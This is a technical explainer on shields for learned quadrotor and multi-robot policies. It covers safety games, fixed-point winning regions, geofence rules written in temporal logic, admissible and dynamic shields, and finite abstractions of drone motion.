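# Shielding Learned Policies of Quadrotors and Multi-Robot Teams

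## Shields, safety games and learned robot policies

A quadrotor is an aircraft that flies on four rotors and steers by changing their speeds. Reinforcement learning is one way to produce its control software. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns to favor those that bring higher rewards. The result is a learned policy, which maps observations to actions and is usually a neural network. A shield is a second program that restricts the policy to actions after which the robot can still obey a given safety rule, such as "never enter a cell that holds a building". Engineers compute the shield from the rule and a model of the robot's surroundings, without examining the policy's internals.

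Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which respond to a continuing stream of inputs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shields to programs that are still learning. The account below is based on their construction.

### Why a penalty for crashing does not rule out crashes

If a large penalty for crashing replaces the shield, a drone can learn about the penalty only by crashing. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a delivery drone that flies over a city grid, earns a reward for delivering a package, and loses some for hitting a building. It may by luck never hit a building during training, but otherwise it learns about the penalty by flying into one. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement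 Learning via Shielding*, make the same point about two robots that each earn 10 for reaching the end of a small map and lose 1 for a collision. The robots have to explore the actions that cause collisions to learn the penalty.

A policy trained with a crash penalty can still risk a crash when the expected reward is high enough. Suppose a shortcut between two buildings gains 5 points and a crash loses 1,000. A policy that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut whenever the chance of a crash is below 1 in 200. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers the break-even point to 1 in 2,000, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. A neural network also only approximates the best policy, so it can take the shortcut even when the chance of a crash is above the break-even point.

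In experiments, penalties for unsafe behaviour have not guaranteed safety. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for five problems, including cruise control and an industrial oil pump, with crash penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000. Higher penalties made the controllers safer but did not guarantee safety, and the best-performing unshielded controllers violated the safety requirements. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) put an agent on slippery ground next to lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for entering the lava. Without a shield, the agent earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. A very large penalty can also reduce task performance. In a grid world with bombs, Alshiekh's group found that an unshielded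 learner with large penalties never reached the top score that the other learners did.

Penalties sometimes work without a shield. When the delivery drone had to avoid a second, hostile drone, the unshielded learner eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. However, it collided many times while learning, and the method does not guarantee the same result on other problems.

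### Markov decision processes and Markov games

The standard model for this kind of learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a starting state, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. Given a state s and an action a, P(s, a) is a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends on the present state and action only, and on nothing earlier. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum

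r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

A quadrotor's state can be quite small. In *Curriculum-based Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Robust Stabilization of a Quadrotor* (2025), it is twelve numbers, three each for position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity. Safety enters this formulation only through the reward R, if at all, as one more quantity to trade off against the others.

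With several robots, the model becomes a Markov game. Each robot i of n has its own action set Aⁱ and reward function Rⁱ, and the next state depends on the joint action, the tuple (a¹, …, aⁿ) of the actions all robots take in one step. In an example from ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, a blue robot stands directly to the left of an orange one, and orange moves left. They collide if blue stays put, but not if blue also moves left. Whether orange's move is safe depends on what blue does, so a shield has to check the two actions together. The number of joint actions grows quickly as robots are added. With five moves per robot, two robots have 25 joint actions and six have 15,625.

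### Safety rules as formulas and automata

A shield needs a rule that a computer can check. Most of the literature writes such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, an endless sequence of steps. Three operators are enough here:

- "Always p" (written G p or □p) holds if p is true at every step.
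- "Next p" (X p) holds if p is true one step later.
- "p until q" (p U q) holds if q becomes true at some step and p is true at every step before it.

Shields enforce safety properties. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "Never collide" is a safety property because nothing that happens after a collision can undo the violation. "Reach the target within 30 minutes" is also one, because a drone that misses the deadline has violated it permanently. "Reach the target eventually" is not, because a drone that has not yet arrived might still do so. "Hover until clearance arrives" is not a safety property either, because it also requires that clearance eventually arrives, which no finite trace can rule out. A shield can directly enforce only the narrower rule that the drone must not stop hovering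 before clearance arrives.

Alshiekh and colleagues work through a water tank, which is simpler than a drone and shows every step. The tank holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. Outflow is anywhere from 0 to 1 liter per second; inflow is 1 to 2 liters per second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The part about closing reads

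G( (open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close) )

or in words: whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it is also closed at the two steps after that.

An algorithm then turns the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a finite set Q of memory states. At each step, the automaton reads the current observation and action and moves to its next state. The states in a subset F are safe, and a trace satisfies the rule exactly when the automaton never leaves F. For the valve, the state records how long ago the setting last changed. A rule that only bans certain positions, such as a simple geofence, needs one safe state and one error state.

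### The safety game and its winning region

The rule alone is not enough to identify dangerous actions, because whether an action is dangerous depends on what happens next. Building a shield therefore also requires a model of the environment. This model is another finite automaton over observations and actions, and it accepts every sequence the real system could produce. It contains no probabilities and need not be detailed. For the tank, the water level and the bounds on the flows are enough, and for a drone, the designer can leave out the temperature and the delivery address.

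Combining the two automata gives a safety game, a two-player game on a finite graph. Each game state pairs a rule state with an environment state, and the water-tank game has 602 game states. The controller picks actions, and the environment picks any outcome that the model permits. The controller wins if play stays in safe states forever.

Being in a safe state is not the same as being safe. A car one meter from a cliff at full speed has broken no rule yet. What the shield needs is the winning region W, the set of states from which the controller can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. Write succ(s, a) for the set of all states that could follow when the controller takes action a in state s. The computation starts from all safe states and repeatedly deletes those that offer no way to remain:

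W₀ = F

Wᵢ₊₁ = { s in Wᵢ : some action a has succ(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ }

Deleting states in one round can leave other states with no action that keeps play inside the remaining set, so the next round deletes those too. The process must stop because the graph is finite and deleted states never return. The states that remain form W, the greatest fixed point, which is the largest set of safe states that each have an action that keeps play inside the set. W must be the largest such set because the empty set also meets these conditions, and a shield built on it would be useless.

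An algorithm can also find the dangerous states by working backward from the crashes, in time linear in the size of the graph. In the delivery-drone grid that Könighofer and colleagues describe, cell 4A lies next to buildings at 5A and 5B, and the wind blows from the southwest. A drone at 4A hits a building if it heads east, and the wind may carry it into 5B if it heads north. The first round therefore marks 4A as dangerous, even though a drone there has not yet crashed. Later rounds mark the cells from which the wind can force a crash in two steps, then in three.

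Once W is at hand, the shield follows in one line:

allowed(s) = { a : succ(s, a) ⊆ W }

This set contains at least one action for every s in W, since otherwise the procedure would have deleted s. Every allowed action keeps the robot in W. A robot that starts in W therefore stays there as long as it obeys the shield.

In the water tank, the shield enforces two thresholds that the rule does not state. It forbids opening the valve above 93 liters, because opening it commits the system to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 liters per second, possibly with no outflow. A tank at 94 liters could therefore reach the forbidden 100. When the water gets too low, the shield opens the valve and holds it open until the level reaches 4 liters, because the tank could lose 3 liters if the valve closed.

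To run alongside a policy, the shield takes the form of a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on its current state and its current input. Alshiekh and colleagues divide the turns slightly differently from the formulas above. The environment first reveals an observation l, the controller answers with a, and the game moves from state g to a single next state δ(g, l, a). A state g then belongs to W if for every l there is an a with δ(g, l, a) in W. The machine's output is

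λ(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) in W }

and after the policy has picked an action from that list, the machine moves to δ(g, l, a). All the heavy computation happens beforehand. In flight the shield only looks up its current state in a table.

Alshiekh's group also prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. For any action it blocks, they construct an MDP that is consistent with the environment model and all observations so far, and in which that action leads to a violation with positive probability no matter what the learner does afterward. A shield that relies only on that model must therefore block the action. The proof is relative to the model, and a shield built from a coarse model blocks many actions that would be harmless in the real world.

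### Pre-shields and post-shields

The machine just described is a pre-shield: it hands the policy a list of allowed actions before the policy chooses. A post-shield waits for the choice a and corrects it only where necessary:

λ(g, l, a) = a if δ(g, l, a) is in W, and otherwise a′

where a′ is some action with δ(g, l, a′) in W. Both enforce the same rule, and the choice between them is mostly practical. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask over its actions. Proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, two widely used algorithms, have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, including a finished policy that nobody can retrain.

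A shield that replaces unsafe actions needs a rule for choosing the replacement a′. It can be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the policy itself rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. For teams, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues replace an unsafe joint action with a safe one that changes as few robots' actions as possible. Replacement also makes it unclear which action the learner should credit with the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two conventions for this, and under both, the final policy can still choose unsafe actions, so the shield then has to stay on after training.

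A controller's performance also depends on when the shield is added. Brorholt and colleagues call a shield used during training a "pre-shield" and one added afterward a "post-shield", which is a different distinction from the one above. In their cruise-control test, the controller trained with the shield had a cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for one shielded only after training. The second controller had learned to rely on moves that the shield then blocked.

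### What the guarantee rests on

A shield computed from a safety game guarantees that no violation occurs, whatever the environment does within the model. If another aircraft may do anything, the winning region can be empty, and then no such shield exists. A probabilistic shield instead uses an MDP and blocks an action only when the probability that it leads to a violation is above a chosen threshold. If the shield would block every action available to the drone, Pranger and Könighofer's software falls back on the least risky one.

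Either guarantee holds only if the model covers everything the real system can do. For an absolute shield, every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in reality must also be possible in the model. For a probabilistic shield, the model's probabilities must also be correct or at least conservative. If the environment ever does something the model excludes, the guarantee no longer applies from that point on. The game counts this as a win for the controller, because the controller only has to work in environments that fit the model.

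Even a very small gap in the model can make a shield fail. Brorholt and colleagues built their model by dividing the state space of a bouncing ball into cells, simulating a few starting points in each, and recording which cells the ball reached. With four starting points per cell, the model missed some transitions, and a shielded agent acting at random reached an unsafe state. With sixteen, a million test episodes produced no violations, which is strong statistical evidence of safety but not a proof. A rigorous calculation for the same problem on a finer grid took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for the sampled version, which explains why people accept the weaker result.

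A shield's guarantee also depends on accurate perception. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but if the camera software classifies a glass wall as open sky, the shield looks up the wrong state and allows the crash. Pranger and Könighofer have automated most of the steps from model to running shield, and they identify the model as the remaining requirement.

### The layers of a quadrotor controller

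So far "action" has meant whatever the policy outputs. On a quadrotor, that output could be any of several quantities, because the flight software is a stack of controllers, each of which sets the target for the one below. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* describes this arrangement for a widely used open-source autopilot, and Bitcraze's *Controllers in the Crazyflie* describes it for a palm-sized research drone. The position controller compares the drone's position with its target position and computes a target velocity. The velocity controller converts this into a tilt and a total thrust, since a quadrotor moves sideways by tilting. The attitude controller converts the tilt into rotation rates, and the last controller converts those into motor commands.

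| Layer | Order it receives | Order it passes down | Loop rate on the Crazyflie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint (position) | target position | target velocity | 100 Hz |
| Velocity | target velocity | tilt and thrust | 100 Hz |
| Attitude | target tilt | rotation rates | 500 Hz |
| Rotation rate | rotation rates | motor commands | 500 Hz |

An outside program can send commands at any of these levels, and the controllers below that level work as usual. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022) sorts earlier learned policies into those that output velocities or waypoints, those that output total thrust and rotation rates, and those that control each rotor separately. Lower-level commands seem to work better for agile flight. In tests on the simulation platform *OmniDrones* (2023), policies that commanded the rotors or the rotation rates consistently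 performed best, while velocity commands were too coarse for tasks that needed fine control. Better tuning of the conventional controllers might narrow the gap.

Shields, by contrast, tend to work at the waypoint layer. In both drone demonstrations by Könighofer and colleagues, the shield filters moves from one grid cell to the next. The size of the game is a good reason to work at this layer. Dividing each of a quadrotor's twelve state values into just ten intervals gives 10¹² cells, whereas dividing position alone gives a thousand. The same group reports that the largest shielding problems solved so far have billions of states.

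If the policy sends speeds straight to the rotors, a shield at this layer has no "move north" action to block. The simplest remedy is to let the policy choose waypoints and leave the motors to conventional controllers, though this makes the drone somewhat less agile. The model must then cover those controllers too. If a gust or a slow velocity loop can leave the drone in the diagonal cell after an order to go north, the game must include that cell among the successors of "north".

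## Geofences and separation rules as automata

Most airspace rules restrict where a drone may be. A geofence is a boundary that an aircraft must stay inside (keep-in) or outside (keep-out). *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for flight tests of a neural-network controller, lists the common shapes: a polygon defined by its corner coordinates, a rectangle between minimum and maximum latitude and longitude, or a point with a radius. To use a geofence in a safety game, an engineer lays a grid over the map and marks every cell that the forbidden area touches. An LTL formula can then refer to the proposition "the drone is in a marked cell", which is true or false at each step.

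### Airspace rules as formulas

The table gives a formula for each common type of rule, with made-up numbers. The last column shows the number of safe states in the rule's automaton. Each automaton also has one error state.

| Rule | Formula | Safe states |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the fence | G inside | 1 |
| Stay out of zone Z | G ¬z | 1 |
| In zone Z, fly between 30 and 60 meters | G( z → 30 ≤ h ≤ 60 ) | 1 |
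| Stay at least two cells from the other aircraft | G( dist ≥ 2 ) | 1 |
| Leave restricted zone R within two steps | G( r → (X ¬r ∨ XX ¬r) ) | 3 |
| After a low-battery signal, enter no new zone until landing | G( low → (¬enter W landed) ) | 2 |
| After a low-battery signal, land within ten steps | G( low → (landed ∨ X landed ∨ … ∨ X¹⁰ landed) ) | 11 |

Altitude limits often vary by zone. In *Multi-Task Learning for Few-Shot Online Adaptation under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), a simulated quadrotor has to obey such limits and avoid a cylinder of forbidden airspace. The paper uses signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous measurements such as height.

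The height h also needs a fixed reference point. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes software that lets language models command drones. Its code mixed up heights above sea level, heights above the takeoff point and a coordinate axis that points down. This error turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground on five occasions. Even with the correct formula, a shield would make the same mistake if it used the wrong h.

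The separation rule needs no memory, but it makes the game larger because the game state has to contain the positions of both aircraft. A map of 100 cells gives 10,000 pairs of positions. The environment player moves the other aircraft.

Rules that refer to earlier events need an automaton with memory. In the low-battery formula, "enter" is true when the drone's chosen move would take it into a zone it is not already in. W stands for "weak until", and p W q requires p to hold at every step until q becomes true, or forever if q never does. The rule would not be a safety property with U, because p U q also requires q to become true eventually.

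The automaton for this rule has three states: normal, restricted and error. It starts in normal and stays there until a low-battery signal arrives while the drone is in the air. If the drone enters another zone at that step, the automaton goes to error, which it never leaves. Otherwise it goes to restricted. In restricted, a landing leads back to normal, a move into another zone leads to error, and anything else leaves the state unchanged.

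Together, the two low-battery rules in the table can make the shield keep a drone out of a zone even when its battery is full. This happens when the low-battery signal can arrive at any step and the zone has no landing site. If the signal arrived while the drone was there, it could not land in time without entering another zone, so the fixed-point computation deletes every state in that zone.

Memory also makes a shield slower to compute. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) gives six rules for a surveillance aircraft that flies between 15 waypoints. The automaton for "fly only between connected waypoints" has 16 states, and its shield took 12 seconds to compute. When this rule is combined with the rule that the aircraft must reach its landing site within 10 steps of a low-battery signal, the automaton has 115 states, mostly because it has to count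 down the steps, and its shield took 690 seconds.

### A fence in one dimension

An example shows how the fixed point turns a fence into speed limits. A drone flies straight toward a fence d cells away at a speed v between 0 and 3. At each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 and then moves forward by the new speed. The rule is G(d ≥ 0), so the drone may stop at the fence but not cross it.

Round one deletes every state from which even the hardest braking crosses the fence:

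- From (d, v) = (0, 2), the drone can slow to 1 at best, and it ends one cell beyond the fence.
- From (0, 3), it can slow to 2 and ends two cells beyond.
- From (1, 3), it can slow to 2 and ends one cell beyond.

Round two deletes (2, 3). A drone there can brake to speed 2 and stop exactly at d = 0, but this puts it in (0, 2), which round one deleted. Round three finds nothing more to delete. The surviving states are those with

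d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

A drone that brakes from speed v covers v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 0, so its braking distance is v(v − 1)/2 cells.

The shield allows a new speed v′ if the state after the move still satisfies this inequality, that is, if d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2. The drone can therefore move at speed 3 only from six or more cells away, at speed 2 from three or more, and at speed 1 from one or more.

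At (3, 2), the shield allows the drone to brake or hold its speed but blocks acceleration. Accelerating would take it to (0, 3), which is still inside the fence. A program that checked only the next position would allow the move, and the drone would cross the fence one step later.

Checking two positions ahead is not enough either. If a drone at (5, 2) accelerates, it reaches d = 2, and it can then brake and reach d = 0. Both positions are legal, but the drone cannot avoid crossing the geofence at the next step. The fixed-point computation finds such cases at any depth because it repeats until no more states need deleting.

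### What happens after a violation

A drone can still end up outside the winning region, for example when a gust is stronger than any in the model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls for a fallback in such cases, such as braking or landing. In the fence example, a drone at (2, 3) that brakes as hard as it can overshoots the fence by one cell before it stops.

Humphrey and colleagues consider a different case, in which the shield replaces a command before it can break the rule. Their shield sits between the mission planner and the autopilot. The planner is a human operator together with software that turns the operator's orders into waypoints. When the shield overwrites a waypoint, the aircraft obeys the rules but is no longer where the planner assumes it is.

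The example starts with an order to watch waypoint 12, which lies in a restricted zone that the aircraft must leave within two steps. The planner sends the aircraft to 12 and tells it to stay, but the shield sends it to 15 instead. The operator then asks for waypoint 13, and the planner issues the command as though the aircraft were still at 12. No direct route leads from 15 to 13, so the shield routes the aircraft through 14. If the operator now orders it back to 12, the shield has to deviate again, so one bad command can lead to an endless series of corrections.

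The original shields from Bloem's group were k-stabilizing, meaning that after a bad command they deviate from the planner for at most k consecutive steps. If a second bad command arrives during those steps, the shield still enforces the rule but no longer minimizes its deviations. No k-stabilizing shield exists for the surveillance mission, because the operator can keep giving orders that stop the aircraft from catching up.

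An admissible shield guarantees the shortest possible recovery wherever it can guarantee one. Elsewhere, it picks the correction that would end the deviation soonest if the planner's later commands help. For example, if the aircraft is at 14, the planner assumes it is at 13, and the operator orders it to wait at 13, the aircraft can catch up by flying to 13. Such helpful commands should be common in practice because operators are not trying to defeat the shield. An admissible shield can also recover when further bad commands arrive during the recovery.

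The shield is computed in three main steps. First, a monitor tracks where the aircraft might be according to the planner. After an illegal command, the intended legal command is unknown, so the monitor tracks every possibility. Second, a safety game ensures that the shield obeys the rules and deviates from the planner's commands only during recovery. Third, a final game, which the shield wins if no recovery lasts forever, determines which corrections it makes. Because the monitor tracks sets of states, computing time can grow exponentially with the number of states in the rule's automaton.

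With a cooperative planner, the shields could recover within 3 or 4 steps on a map of 8 waypoints, 5 to 7 steps on the map of 15, and 6 steps on a map of 31. On the largest map, a shield for four of the six rules took 238 seconds to compute. The study reports no run that combined all six rules and no flight tests.

A learned policy needs this kind of recovery less if it observes the drone's actual position at every step, because it then chooses its next action from wherever the shield has sent the drone. The need returns when a policy commits to a route several steps ahead.

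### Zones that change in flight

The shields above assume a fixed map, but an authority can close an area while a drone is in the air. With n zones that may each be open or closed, there are 2ⁿ possible rules. Computing a shield for each rule in advance is impossible for large n, and computing one from scratch during flight is slow. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, do part of the computation before flight and the rest during it.

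Before the flight, their program computes one shield per zone, as if that zone were the only one closed. During the flight, it takes the shields of all closed zones and keeps only the actions they all allow. The result can contain dead ends. Suppose a drone reaches a fork where the left branch leads into zone A and the right branch into zone B. The shield for A allows only the right branch and the shield for B only the left, so no action remains when both zones are closed. The program therefore runs the fixed-point computation again to remove such states and any states that lead unavoidably to them. This is faster than starting over because it can skip every action that a shield has already ruled out. They prove that, within the finite model, the combined shield blocks no more than a shield computed from scratch would.

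The method was tested on a simulated ground robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. The robot sees a small square around itself, which on the coarsest grid contains 400 cells, any of which could hold an obstacle. Preparing for all 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations would be infeasible, but computing the 400 separate shields took about three minutes, including the time to build the finite model. The same preparation took 19 minutes on the finest grid. During a run, updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and was up to five times faster than recomputing it. That is still slow for a robot whose model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. The robot also sometimes got stuck, described in the paper as a known problem with shields.

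Changing shields while a robot is moving is also risky, because the new shield may not cover the robot's current state. Corsi and colleagues treat everything outside the robot's view as an obstacle and keep the old shield in use until a new one covers the robot's state. Their safety proof assumes that obstacles never move, so it does not apply to a zone that closes suddenly. If an authority puts up a fence two cells ahead of a drone flying at speed 3, the drone's state is (2, 3) and it cannot stop in time. To protect drones at full speed, the authority would have to announce the fence while they are at least three cells away.

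### Fences that no shield can enforce

A rule is unrealizable if its winning region is empty, so that no shield can enforce it. The rule in the fence example becomes unrealizable if wind can push the drone one extra cell toward the fence at each step. The drone cannot fly backward, so even when it hovers, it may drift one cell closer to the fence per step. The deletions start at the fence and spread outward until no state is left.

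When the winning region is empty, the engineer needs to know what to change. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for the shortest way the environment can force a violation. An unconditional explanation is a fixed list of environment moves that works whatever the controller does, such as a steady wind. In a conditional explanation, the environment's moves depend on what the controller has done so far. The program writes out the rule for k steps and uses a solver to check whether such moves exist. If the solver finds none, the program increases k.

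One of their examples is a simulated drone that flies among four circular danger zones. The rule allows the drone to spend at most one of any five consecutive steps inside a zone. The drone can move itself by at most 0.5 units per step along each axis, but wind can push it by up to 0.6. The wind can therefore move the drone at least 0.1 units per step even when the drone resists, and so force it into a zone. An unconditional explanation shows that the wind is too strong for the drone. A conditional explanation shows that the model lets the wind change direction from one step to the next, which the authors consider unrealistic. In either case, the engineer can tighten the model's limits on the wind until a shield exists, but the shield's guarantee then covers only weather within those limits.

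Unconditional explanations take much less time to find. On a set of industrial specifications, the faster method for finding them searched 100 steps in 8 to 14 seconds, after 3 to 7 seconds of preparation. Searching only 10 steps for conditional explanations took 341 to 5,343 seconds. However, a failed search for an unconditional explanation does not prove that a shield exists, because the environment may have to react to the drone to win.

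### Geofences in current autopilots

Current autopilots also have geofences, but they typically respond to a breach by switching to a preset flight mode. PX4 checks the drone's distance from its home position, its altitude above home and any custom fences. The operator can set it to do nothing, warn, loiter, return, land or terminate the flight after a breach. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, can also block changes of flight mode until the vehicle is back inside the fence. Its Loiter mode works more like a shield because it keeps the vehicle from crossing the fence.

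These functions protect the drone only if someone has set them up. *Geofence Failsafe Trigger*, a page in the drone maker DeltaQuad's manual, lists the radius and altitude limits as off by default. The language-model interface mentioned above runs its own second fence because the autopilot gives no warning when its fence is disabled or missing.

PX4 rejects a fence that does not include the home position. During flight, it also rejects a fence that the drone would breach immediately. This second check is weaker than checking that the drone is in the winning region, because it passes a drone at (2, 3), which has not breached the fence yet but will.

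Runtime-assurance systems, which monitor an untrusted controller and hand control to a trusted one when necessary, often use a similar switch. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a simple version for a six-rotor drone, in which a recovery controller takes over whenever the drone comes within a fixed distance δ of the fence, whatever its speed. The paper uses this rule as a baseline for a learned switch.

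A switch that starts braking at a fixed distance δ from the fence needs a δ large enough for the fastest approach. In the one-dimensional example, δ must be 5, since a drone six cells away can still move three cells at speed 3 and needs the remaining three to stop. The switch would therefore take control of a slow drone five cells from the fence, while the shield would let the same drone continue right up to the fence.

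A switch takes over completely, whereas a shield replaces one action and leaves the next one to the policy. In the flight tests covered by the 2022 hazard analysis, a safety pilot takes over from the neural network when the aircraft exceeds certain limits, and separate monitors handle geofences and collisions.

Another approach adjusts the commands during flight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports F-16 flight tests of control barrier functions, which measure how close a continuous state is to leaving a safe set. In one test, the pilot flew straight at a geofence with the nose about five degrees down, so the jet approached the geofence and its minimum altitude at the same time. The system banked the jet to about 60 degrees to turn it away from the geofence and pulled up at 1 to 3 g to keep it above the minimum altitude.

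## Finite models of quadrotor motion

The drone in the fence example has a state of two whole numbers, a distance and a speed. A quadrotor's state has twelve values, all continuous. *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control* (Bernini, Bessa et al., 2021) gives the equations of motion for ten of them on a Crazyflie 2.0: the altitude, three velocities, the roll, pitch and yaw angles, and three rates of rotation. The other two, the horizontal coordinates, do not affect these ten, but a shield needs them to enforce a geofence.

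The usual way to model quadrotor motion as a finite game is to divide the range of each state variable into intervals and treat each resulting box-shaped cell of the state space as one state of the game.

### How the grid grows

The number of cells is the number of intervals raised to the power of the number of values.

| Values in the grid | Cells with 10 intervals per value | Cells with 20 intervals per value |
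|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 10¹² | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Position and velocity | 10⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁷ |
| Position and velocity, with a separate grid for each axis | 3 × 10² | 1.2 × 10³ |

Ten intervals divide a 100 m long arena into cells 10 m long, which is too coarse for flying between buildings. Halving the cell width in all twelve dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 4,096.

A quadrotor moves the same way wherever it is. This symmetry lets an engineer compute its displacement once for each combination of velocity, attitude and rotation rate, then reuse the result at every position. The model takes less time to build, but the game is no smaller, because it must still track position to account for the obstacles.

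### From continuous motion to transitions

Corsi and colleagues, whose shields for changing zones appeared in the previous section, build their finite model in the standard way. They divide the state space into equal cells, choose a finite set of inputs, and assume that the robot holds each input for one sampling period. For each cell and input, their program computes a set that contains every state the robot could be in at the end of the period, given any starting point in the cell and any disturbance within stated limits. The model has a transition under that input from the cell to every cell the set touches. Their ground robot has three state values (two for position and one for heading) and 85 inputs, one for each combination of 5 speeds and 17 turn rates.

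One axis of a drone's motion is enough to show the calculation. Let each cell cover 1 m of position and 1 m/s of velocity, and let the drone hold an acceleration a of −1, 0 or +1 m/s² for one second. Then

p′ = p + v + a/2

v′ = v + a

Suppose the drone's position is between k and k + 1 and its velocity is between 0 and 1. With a = 0, it ends between k and k + 2, so the model needs transitions to two cells. With a = −1, it ends between k − 0.5 and k + 1.5, which overlaps three cells, and its velocity is then between −1 and 0. If wind can shift the drone by up to 0.6 m either way, this last position interval widens to between k − 1.1 and k + 2.1, which overlaps five cells.

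Without wind, each acceleration leads to at most three cells per axis. A joint model of all three axes therefore has up to 27 successors for each of 27 combinations of accelerations. With 10⁶ cells, the joint model has up to 729 million transitions. Three separate models, one per axis, with 100 cells each have at most 2,700 transitions in total.

The environment player may pick any of these successors, which makes the model pessimistic. In a corridor 3 m long with a wall at each end, the fixed-point computation deletes every state, although a drone at rest in the middle could hover there forever. Because the model records only that the velocity is between 0 and 1 m/s, the environment can move the drone as if it were hovering at one step and flying at almost 1 m/s at the next. With these cells, a winning region exists only if the corridor is at least 4 m long. Halving both cell widths reduces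 this minimum to 1.5 m.

Corsi and colleagues describe the method as sound but incomplete. Every shield it produces is safe under the model's assumptions, but the method may fail to find a shield that exists, or may find one that covers too few states. No algorithm can avoid this for nonlinear systems in general, because the underlying control problem is undecidable. Smaller cells make the shield more permissive but take longer to process. In their tests, the finest grid had about four times as many state cells as the coarsest and took 19 minutes to prepare instead of about three.

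A finite input set also restricts the policy. If the policy can output any real-valued speed, the shield has to map that speed to a value in the set. Corsi and colleagues replace a blocked input with the nearest allowed one, but note that this rule does not guarantee good long-term performance.

### When a finite model is safe to use

Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, state exactly how a finite model must match the real system. Let F(x, u) be the set of states that the drone can reach from state x in one period with input u, and let F̂(q, u) be the successors of cell q in the finite model. Let Q be a relation that pairs every state with at least one cell. Q is a feedback refinement relation if two conditions hold for every pair (x, q):

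- Every input that the model permits in q is also available to the drone at x.
- For every such input u, Q(F(x, u)) ⊆ F̂(q, u).

The second condition means that whatever state the drone actually reaches, the model has a transition to every cell paired with that state. Applying this at each step shows that the cells the drone passes through always form a legal play of the game. A shield that wins every play therefore also wins the one the real drone follows. Reissig and colleagues also prove the converse, that Q must satisfy both conditions if every controller that works with the finite model reproduces its behavior on the real system.

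If the cells do not overlap and the sensors are exact, Q is a function from states to cells, as in *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017). With inexact sensors, Q can pair a state with several cells. For example, if a position estimate can be off by 20 cm, the estimator may report either of two cells when a drone is near their shared edge, so the model needs transitions to both.

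Earlier work mostly relied on the alternating simulation relation, a looser condition that allows the real input to differ from the model's input and requires a transition to only one of the cells paired with the new state. Reissig and colleagues show by example that a controller built on this relation may need the exact state of the system. The controller may also have to include the whole finite model, which can have millions of states and billions of transitions. With a feedback refinement relation, the shield needs only the number of the current cell. The requirement that the real and model inputs be equal also suits shields, because a shield should pass a safe action through unchanged.

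A single missing transition breaks the second condition, as it did for the bouncing ball in the first section. A transition can also be missing because the assumed disturbance is too small. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) chose the limits on disturbance and sensor error for a small racecar so that the model could reproduce all of its recorded drives. Flight logs can be used in the same way for a quadrotor, but a gust stronger than any in the logs can still carry the drone into a cell that is not among the listed successors.

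### Crashes between samples

Even a model that meets both conditions can allow a crash, because the conditions compare states only at the sampling instants. Suppose the drone in the corridor with the smaller cells is right next to the wall and moving toward it at just under 0.5 m/s. The shield lets it brake at 1 m/s² for one second, since it will end slightly farther from the wall than it started. Half a second into the maneuver, however, its path extends 12.5 cm beyond the wall. Corsi and colleagues likewise define safety by the states at the sampling instants.

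One remedy is to compute the set of states that the drone can pass through during the whole period and to block the input if this set touches an obstacle. This increases the length of the shortest safe corridor from 1.5 m to 2 m. A cruder remedy is to enlarge every obstacle by half the distance the drone can cover in one period, since the drone is always within that distance of its position at the nearest sample. At 10 m/s and a period of 0.1 seconds, this margin is 0.5 m.

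### Planning with a proven tracking error

A shield that chooses velocities or waypoints can leave attitude and rotation rates to the lower-level controllers, so the grid needs only position, or position and velocity. The drone will not follow the commanded path exactly, so the shield must allow for how far the drone can stray.

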